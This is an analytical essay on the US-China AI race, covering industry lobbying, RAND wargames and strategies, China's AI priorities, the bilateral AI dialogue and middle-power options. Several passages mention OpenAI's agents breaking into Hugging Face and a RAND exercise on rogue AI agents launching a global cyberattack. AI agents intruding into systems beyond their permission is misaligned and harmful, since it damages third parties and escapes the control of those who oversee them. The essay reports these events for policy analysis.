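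Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," in remarks that Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) also carries. He argued that being first would make the United States better able to deal with the dangers, particularly those from its adversaries.

This resembles Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead makes safety possible. But Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to use some of its lead for a pause, whereas Trump said America was already ahead and still refused to slow down. It is unclear how large the lead would have to be before his administration used any of it for safety. Clayton's argument also applies best to threats from other countries, and the attack on Hugging Face did not come from another country.

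In November Amodei proposed going further than the accord. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Unlike the accord and the chip bills, these speed limits directly target an intelligence explosion. Amodei still rejected a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

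### How AI companies promoted the race

Several of the people who warned Washington about China had a commercial interest in doing so. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies won contracts, tighter export controls and lighter regulation by invoking a race with China. In the Transformer article, which draws on that research, one of the four writes that American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

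| Who | The warning | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Restricting facial recognition and similar technology would let Chinese competitors get ahead | Lighter regulation after a privacy scandal |
| A national AI commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, 2021 | America was not prepared for China's progress | Its industry members could benefit from a proposed fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending |
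| Alex Karp of Palantir | Either America would own AI or China and Russia would | Defence contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | Defence work, including a $249 million contract in 2022 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The survival of the free world was at stake | An investment fund that came to manage over $1.5 billion |

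The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang also took out a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling him that America must win the "AI war". The industry's message has been consistent. Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg's August 2026 call for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which came eight years after he gave the Senate a similar warning.

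The record shows that these people had a motive and that officials listened to them. The evidence that their lobbying changed policy is weaker, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI. Wang, for example, gave his warning to a House subcommittee in 2023, a year after his company received its contract, so the warning can't have been the reason for it. Some of these people have also argued against a race for monopoly, including Schmidt and Wang, who co-wrote the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction.

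### Whether an interested party can be right

Companies that profit from claims about the AI race may still be telling the truth, and Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race sincerely believe in it. Commercial motives alone can't explain everything the advocates say, because their interests conflict. Chip sellers gain from exports to China, for example, while Anthropic wants to restrict those exports. Biden's officials used the race to justify controls, and Trump's used it to justify deregulation.

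Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity than its essays. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world with majority owners in restricted regions such as China. That meant giving up some revenue. Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had less to lose than they did from a slower race. He thinks Amodei's concern may be genuine but does not want the industry to regulate itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, prefers to take Amodei at his word and look for flaws in the argument.

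A company's sincerity matters less when outsiders can check its claims. Independent estimates support Anthropic's claim that the United States has far more AI compute than China, but nobody has similarly confirmed that a lead in models would bring lasting dominance. Critics' funding deserves the same scrutiny. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving also funded RAND and other organisations that Transformer's article credits with shaping Biden's policy.

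Officials have the most trouble checking how much AI research is already automated. The companies hold that information, and they can benefit from exaggerating the amount to investors or understating it to regulators. Evaluators embedded in the companies could give Clayton's group a more independent source, if the companies let them report their findings to the government.

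## How strategists and scholars have received the scenarios

RAND uses games to rehearse crises such as a company telling the White House that it has built AGI, when officials would have to decide whether to believe the claim before deciding how to respond. RAND began a research programme on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations so far. Philanthropic gifts fund part of the work.

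Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, acknowledge that the timing and effects of AGI are uncertain, but they consider it technically credible. They argue that assuming otherwise would leave the United States "intellectually bankrupt" on the day AGI arrived. That risk is a good reason to plan, even for someone who thinks AGI unlikely, because planning takes few resources. The risk gives less support to expensive or provocative measures, which make sense only if a decisive lead is reasonably likely.

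### The Two Moonshots exercise

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 games based on nine crises. Girven, who describes the series for RAND, says the players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. In each two-hour game, they act as senior advisers to the president. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present the options, and the players recommend a course of action.

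In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a crisis scenario called Two Moonshots. It begins with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

The players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a chance to help the laboratories by giving them sensitive or even classified data.

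The players' advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do for its first owner. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They also gave more thought to measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity would have given up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

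The players wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI gives a durable advantage. Girven adds that the government needs reliable ways to verify technical claims, a framework for working with the laboratories, and the ability to act fast.

The games cannot show whether such an advantage exists, because the players brought their own beliefs about it. They do show that this belief can divide advisers who have read the same briefing. But the evidence is thin. Girven's totals average about 13 players a game, so the six runs probably involved about 80 people, none of whom faced real consequences. The crisis also starts with a Chinese crash programme, and critics of the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project said there was little evidence of one.

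The game is more realistic in that a company, not the government, claims the breakthrough. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal does not assume that superintelligence will arrive, and he wants a strategy that works however AI power is divided among states and companies.

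### A strategy for surviving the race

Frelinger and Mueller published their AGI Rideout strategy in April 2026. Their goal is for the United States to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, not to win the race or slow it down. In a podcast interview, RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the race to shooting the rapids on an unmapped river, where the current carries the boat forward whatever the crew does and the crew's main job is to keep it upright. They think governments have only limited influence over AI progress and cannot see far ahead.

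The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared a surprise attack that would destroy their weapons, so they had reason to launch quickly in a crisis. By the late 1960s, both had forces that could survive, or "ride out", a first strike, so their leaders had more time to think. Frelinger and Mueller want leaders to have similar confidence about AI. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and would develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival's breakthrough would not force it into a desperate response.

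Resilience worked during the Cold War because submarines could hide and silos could withstand all but a close hit. Nobody knows whether similar protection against superintelligence is possible. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, even a country that came second could survive the transition. If Aschenbrenner is right, resilience would only postpone defeat. Frelinger expects AI to advance unevenly, which could make the transition longer than many people imagine. A long transition would leave time to build defences, which an intelligence explosion lasting a few months might not.

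### A strategy for keeping options open

RAND published a broader strategy, Freedom of Action, in September 2026. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 473* that the strategy is meant to preserve America's ability to gain a geopolitical advantage while ensuring that humanity survives the transition with "agency", meaning control over its own future. RAND compares seven possible strategies.

| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
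|---|---|---|
| Coexistence with AI | Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' projects |
| Coexistence with AI | Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China, using pooled compute and shared governance |
| Coexistence with AI | Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, gradual deployment, independent testing and the ability to recover from accidents |
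| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt to AI development above set thresholds |
| Denial | Deterrence | Stop its own most advanced projects and prevent foreign ones, destroying them if necessary |
| Denial | Continuity of Society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements that could survive if everything else failed |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Let markets and rapid development make AI safer as it becomes more useful |

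Which of these makes sense depends on five things nobody yet knows.

| Uncertainty | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Building and deploying advanced AI is more attractive | Restrain AI or find other ways to protect civilisation |
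| Can people cooperate to hold AI development back? | Cooperative strategies are possible | Only coercion could restrain it |
| Can one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage? | Acting alone may make sense if the United States can stay dominant | Nobody can use AI to dictate terms to the world |
| Can technology controls suppress AI projects? | Deterrence is possible | Some actors can press ahead while others hold back |

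A bid for dominance can succeed only if one actor can gain a decisive advantage, the United States can suppress its rivals' projects, and people can live safely with the AI that results. If models spread too easily for anyone to gain a decisive advantage, the bid could provoke rivals and achieve nothing.

RAND therefore recommends funding measures now that would be useful in many futures. These include AI safety research, tools for verifying international agreements, better information about compute at home and abroad, and emergency plans. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes or seatbelts.

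Keeping every option open has problems that money cannot solve. China may be unable to tell whether the United States intends to dominate or only wants the ability to. Secrecy that would help Dominance could also destroy the trust that Co-Development needs. Some options also expire, since an agreement to share power is much easier to reach before anyone knows who will win.

The two RAND strategies also differ on how much governments can control. Frelinger and Mueller expect AI to advance largely under its own momentum, whereas Moratorium and Deterrence assume that Washington could at least stop its own companies. If Frelinger and Mueller are right, those two options may not be available.

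In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for goals that people on different sides could share. They argue that humanity needs a society in which people and AI coexist and people keep meaningful control, as well as a global security system stable enough for that society to develop. Each depends on the other, so someone who fears China and someone who fears misaligned AI have reason to work on both. Freedom of Action includes similar goals. These goals are broad enough to attract wide agreement, but they do not settle whether Washington should slow down if that means losing its lead.

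Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman begin a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by noting that people disagree about whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether rivals can quickly copy breakthroughs, and whether China is determined to win at the frontier (opening reproduced in Kritik Bakış, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Answering yes or no to each question gives eight combinations, and a decisive lead is plausible in only some of them. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, they advise governments to choose a most likely case and then test their policies against more dangerous ones.

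### A decisive lead or a long contest

Some analysts plan for a decisive lead without predicting one. Jacob Stokes, for instance, wrote the CNAS report on AGI and US-China competition without judging whether or when AGI would arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility of a monopoly seriously, but they want rivals to deter any attempt to get one.

Others expect an open-ended competition. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue that AI will affect the balance of power mainly as people apply it to thousands of tasks in business, government, education and the armed forces, and that this may take longer than enthusiasts claim. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) measures success by the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, which makes safety a way to compete.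 A country that gained $500 billion a year from AI but lost $300 billion would do worse by this measure than a more careful one that gained $300 billion and lost $50 billion.

*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, puts the American lead at only two to three months. It argues that AI improves continuously, so no threshold gives a decisive or permanent advantage. But continuous improvement can still lead to a decisive advantage. If growth is smooth but hyperbolic, for example, a follower six months behind ends up with far weaker AI. Critics need to show that growth will level off or that rivals will catch up. The article's better argument is that the economic gains go to whoever spreads AI most widely.

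In another *Foreign Affairs* essay, the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt call the United States and China AI empires. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarises their argument that empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to an outside enemy. Britain, for instance, had to give up imperial assets after 1945 because of its war debts. A Bulgarian summary, *Войната за AI могъщество*, says the decisive question may be which country can pay for a long race, not which reaches AGI first.

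Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt also recall HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship Britain launched in 1906. It was so advanced that it made the rest of Britain's battle fleet obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms. An AI breakthrough could likewise wipe out the leader's earlier advantages if rivals could copy it quickly.

### Critics of the race

Tegmark rejects the race altogether. He responded to the 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project by saying, "An AGI race is a suicide race" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, 2026). Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, wants the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that helped stabilise the Cold War. Ferguson therefore expects a long and extremely dangerous contest.

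In *USA und China*, the Princeton historian Harold James argues that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are trapped in a zero-sum logic, and that both have confused AI's real benefits with the idea that whoever controls it will have almost absolute power. He adds that the United States also hopes AI will bring the faster growth it needs to manage a national debt of over $40 trillion, while China hopes AI will make up for its shrinking workforce. If he is right, disproving the intelligence explosion would not end the race, because both governments would still want AI for domestic reasons.

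Other critics object mainly that the scenarios distract people from more likely problems. In *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*, the journalist Patrick McGee worries that America will bet on superintelligence and lose to a rival that puts adequate AI to work in its factories, a risk he calls less existential but far more likely than human extinction. The Cipher Brief article says that Washington's strategy overlooks the workers AI will displace. Transformer argues that the story of a race with China crowds out useful policy, and quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

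Planning for AGI does not always have this effect. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma 2026) reports on 26 of RAND's games about economic disruption, in which players considered how to keep society and the economy stable. A scenario focused on beating China is more likely to draw attention away from these problems.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind Transformer's article, calls the AI race "the most dangerous fiction". Yet Amadori and colleagues quote him as accepting that AI might at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely. He disagrees with advocates of a race partly over whether that possibility justifies what governments are doing now.

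### Scenarios as a method

Writing a detailed story forces people to make their assumptions consistent. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to decide how many copies of a stolen model China could run, which showed why theft alone did not let China catch up with the United States. They also made predictions they could grade later, which is not possible with a slogan such as "whoever wins AI, wins."

Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 35% chance. If each step has an 80% chance, the figure falls to 11%. Readers tend to miss this because each event seems to explain the next.

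The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the effect with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations was. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a break with an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

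The chance of a decisive AI lead is the combined probability of every route to it, so such a lead could be likely even if the specific story in *AI 2027* is improbable. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight futures for comparison, including "Cold War 2", in which many groups develop AGI and America's rivals gain power.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 runs of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about possible AI futures, held over four years. They concluded that races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial and that companies' interests are hard to reconcile with those of states. Players could change how events unfolded, but the researchers had designed the game around a race, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The game can therefore show how a race might go wrong, but not how likely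 governments are to start one.

RAND says its aim is preparedness, not prediction, and another of its exercises shows why that is useful. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. RAND published it in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The real attack was far smaller, but officials who had played one of the games would already have thought about who should respond and how.

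### Whether scenarios can provoke a race

If one government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will win everything, it may speed up its AI work. Its rival sees this, suspects a bid for dominance and speeds up too, and each then takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause breaks down when both governments think a safe defeat is worth nothing and a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good. If they instead value a safe defeat at 0.3, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.63 and a mutual pause 0.65, so the pause can hold. A story that convinced both governments that a safe defeat was worth nothing could therefore start a race they would otherwise have avoided.

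Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* summarises a *Foreign Policy* article that compares fears about Chinese AI with the "missile gap" of the 1950s. In 1957, the US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than America planned to deploy. Washington accelerated its own missile programme, but the Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful. Satellite photographs soon helped to correct the mistake. A similar mistake about AI could last longer because satellites cannot photograph algorithms.

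Concern about AI safety may have contributed to the race. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, researchers first became interested in controlling compute to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022, the focus shifted to China and the fear that it would gain unspecified advantages by reaching AGI first. The Wire China calls the idea of a US-China race to AGI powerful but misleading.

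None of this proves that published scenarios caused the race. Companies were already competing for customers and investors, and the United States restricted chip exports to China more than two years before *AI 2027* appeared. Scenarios can also be used to argue for restraint. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later published *AI 2040*, which describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The group presents this one as a recommendation.

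Readers may take a different lesson from a story than its writers intended. *AI 2027* shows a race ending in human extinction, but Vance, who had read it, still doubted that America could pause while China carried on. Organisations that run games could measure how a scenario affects decisions by giving similar groups of players the same crisis, telling only some of them that the first country to reach AGI will win everything, and comparing how many choose to race.

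## How China, Europe and other countries see the race

Vance doubted that America could pause, because he thought China might carry on. Many Americans who argue for speed go further and assume that China is racing to superintelligence.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China could meet its 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 with excellent robots, cameras and medical software, without building a superintelligence. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, launched its "AI+" initiative to spread AI through six broad areas, including scientific research, industry and public administration. The council wants the usage rate of new AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets measure adoption, which Ding considers the key to economic leadership. A government that expected a single model to decide the balance of power would be more likely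 to set targets for its largest computing clusters.

Chinese AI companies also behave much like ordinary competitors. The Cipher Brief reports that ByteDance is competing for the Chinese market with its Doubao chatbot, which has over 100 million daily users. Zhipu earns more than 60% of its revenue by helping businesses deploy AI, and MiniMax earns about 70% from selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud business, while DeepSeek publishes its models to attract researchers. A company could use this income to pay for research on superintelligence, but it would have good reasons to seek the income even without that goal.

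Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the level of secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

China's demand for American chips is further evidence, but harder to interpret. In Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributes a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 to China's efforts to develop competing chips. A government rushing to reach superintelligence would probably want every H200 it could get. But Beijing could be racing and still avoid relying on the H200 if it fears that Washington will cut off the supply again.

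AI is important in China's military plans, but they do not depend on an intelligence explosion. The government said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the armed forces have since made "intelligentisation" an official goal. The term covers using AI in command, weapons and logistics, as the Pentagon also wants to do.

### Would Beijing speed up?

Some leaders of Chinese AI companies want to build AGI or superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the goal. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Wu's plans and Alibaba's $53 billion of investment when it argued that a one-sided American halt would give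 China an enormous advantage.

Alibaba plans to spend far less than the largest American AI companies, which makes it an unlikely winner of a short race. The smaller budget doesn't show that Wu is insincere, since a shortage of advanced chips limits how much Alibaba can usefully spend.

The Communist Party's leaders have been more ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", a broader term that might include a good chatbot.

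China's silence about a race is also weak evidence that it is not racing, because governments can hide their priorities. Mao Zedong publicly dismissed the atomic bomb as a "paper tiger" in 1946 but approved a programme to build one in 1955. Rendall and colleagues allow for this, saying only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to share the American view that AI could give one side a decisive advantage. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the country behind is harder to restrain, because a pause by the leader gives it a chance to overtake. A Chinese government convinced of such an advantage might therefore respond to an American pause by speeding up, unless it feared losing control of AI as much as Washington did.

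The evidence suggests that adoption is Beijing's main priority now, but it cannot show how Beijing would react to an intelligence explosion in the United States. The AI+ targets would not stop the government from changing course. Such a change would probably be visible. China might pool its laboratories' compute, as it does in *AI 2027*, forbid companies from publishing their best models, or buy foreign chips that it now discourages. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have already begun to keep their best models private, but competition between companies could also explain that.

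### How Chinese leaders answer talk of dominance

Chinese leaders usually reject the idea that one country should win. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

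On 13 November, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors that China was not the United States and would not become another one. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that he called for more cooperation on AI and opposed turning technology into a security and political issue.

These positions also serve China's interests. A country with fewer advanced chips gains from open models and looser export controls, and it gains influence when poorer countries build on its software, as in Anthropic's second scenario for 2028.

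Six days after Wang's remarks, Trump took the opposite position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, which Xi chaired. He said that the United States led the world in superintelligence, his administration's term for AI in general, and that it opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

### The US–China AI dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. They began a new series in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the latest trade round had included the first AI dialogue in this series, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

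Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The accounts the two sides gave in November of what their leaders had said about military AI differed more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
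|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military AI, after the leaders met on 19 November | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action autonomously | Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

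The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government still wrote "AI". Neither version commits the countries to limiting how capable their AI systems become.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that an AI agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, the American government might have denied responsibility for a week before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. The channel would let officials talk in such a case, but they would still need another way to find out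 what happened.

The investor Stephen Wu points out that the channel's value also depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, raises similar questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the November talks to define major risks and severe loss of control, and to settle which incidents the countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report. Without reports, it argues, the two sides cannot build a record of cases to learn how the risks develop.

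Setting out American aims on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, and that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese news organisation Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would go further than sharing test methods, since a company that knows how to run a test can still choose not to.

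The military agreement is similarly loose. Bessent described it to CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his account alongside that of Xinhua, China's official news agency, in which Xi speaks only about AI in general. In the nearest precedent, from November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more but is less clear, since it depends on what counts as a "major" action. Neither country has a way to check the other's software.

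*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders were warm toward each other but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The United States had restricted Chinese access to rented chips that week.

It is unclear whether the next session of the dialogue took place on time. United Daily News gave the date as 27 November, and Caixin still described the session as planned for that month when it published Abiri's article on 24 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their conversation was separate from the working sessions that Bessent and He run.

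Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump feels able to approve talks because Trump is confident that America is ahead. If so, American support for the talks could weaken as China catches up, which is when a misunderstanding might be most dangerous.

### Middle powers and the AI supply chain

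Most countries cannot win a race to superintelligence, but many worry about depending on whoever leads in AI. Ahmed and Chorev (2026) argue in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI will frustrate countries' attempts to become self-reliant. They describe a "geopolitical AI stack", the layers of capability a country needs to turn AI into national power. Middle powers that hope to gain influence may fall further behind the great powers. The leaders will also struggle to dominate, because they will still need resources and partners abroad. This gives middle powers some bargaining power, though it would shrink during an intelligence explosion.

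### Building at home

The European Union has chosen to build more of its own computing capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of them would have 500,000 chips, about 7% of what the Institute for Progress expects America to produce in 2026, measured in Nvidia B300s. That could be enough to run good models for European companies and hospitals, but it would not keep Europe level with the leader during an intelligence explosion.

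The investment is therefore mainly a response to ordinary dependence on foreign technology. But some European officials do expect rapid progress. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in May 2025 that AI might approach human reasoning the following year, whereas earlier budget planners had expected this around 2050. European regulation also addresses one danger from the scenarios, the loss of control over AI. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks those with the most advanced models to assess this risk.

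Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should cooperate. He wanted democracies to work together on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. Fear of depending on either makes sense even if AI never improves itself, because foreign suppliers can raise prices or cut off access even for ordinary products.

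### Joining the leader

Britain has tried to stay close to the United States while keeping some expertise of its own. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, including some that could lead to a loss of control, so it responds to the scenarios more directly than most national AI programmes do. But the institute relies on American companies for access to their models, and in *AI 2027* that access fails at the critical time.

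The British government's 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan also aims for domestic companies at the frontier and a 20-fold increase in public research compute by 2030. Those goals are a hedge against dependence on other countries. Britain and France also have submarines armed with nuclear missiles, a hedge that most middle powers lack. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, neither country would have to submit to the winner of the race, however poor their own models were.

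The Gulf states offer money, land and energy in return for American chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with American companies. The Emirates gain an industry that could outlast oil, which is reason enough to build data centres even without an intelligence explosion. If one happened, they would also have a large amount of compute on their territory. But they would depend on American licences for new chips, and Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres showed that hosting data centres can make a country a target.

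### Controlling a bottleneck

The Netherlands has a small economy but one of the strongest positions in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. South Korea has similar, though less complete, control over the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

The Dutch would find it hard to use ASML against the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source developed in San Diego, so Washington can threaten to cut off the company in return. So far, Dutch control over these machines has mostly served American policy. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept them from China since 2019.

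Using a bottleneck also invites retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch suspended their order within weeks. The dispute suggests how quickly a supplier country can come under pressure from its own industries, though it had nothing to do with superintelligence.

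### Pressing for a joint halt

Middle powers could also try to stop the race. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Roussel and colleagues note that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, and that polls found that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence before it is shown to be safe and controllable.

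*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers lead an agreement whose members would renounce superintelligence and use their combined weight to deter the superpowers from building it. Unlike the gigafactories, this plan makes sense only if superintelligence is both possible and dangerous. A country that believed both would see little benefit in a larger data centre, since it would still lose the race and would not be safe if someone else won.

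The coalition would need enough members that carrying out its threats would hurt the superpowers, which could try to divide it by offering individual countries chips or early access to new models. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would be especially valuable members because of their place in the chip supply chain, so Washington would also offer them the most to stay out.
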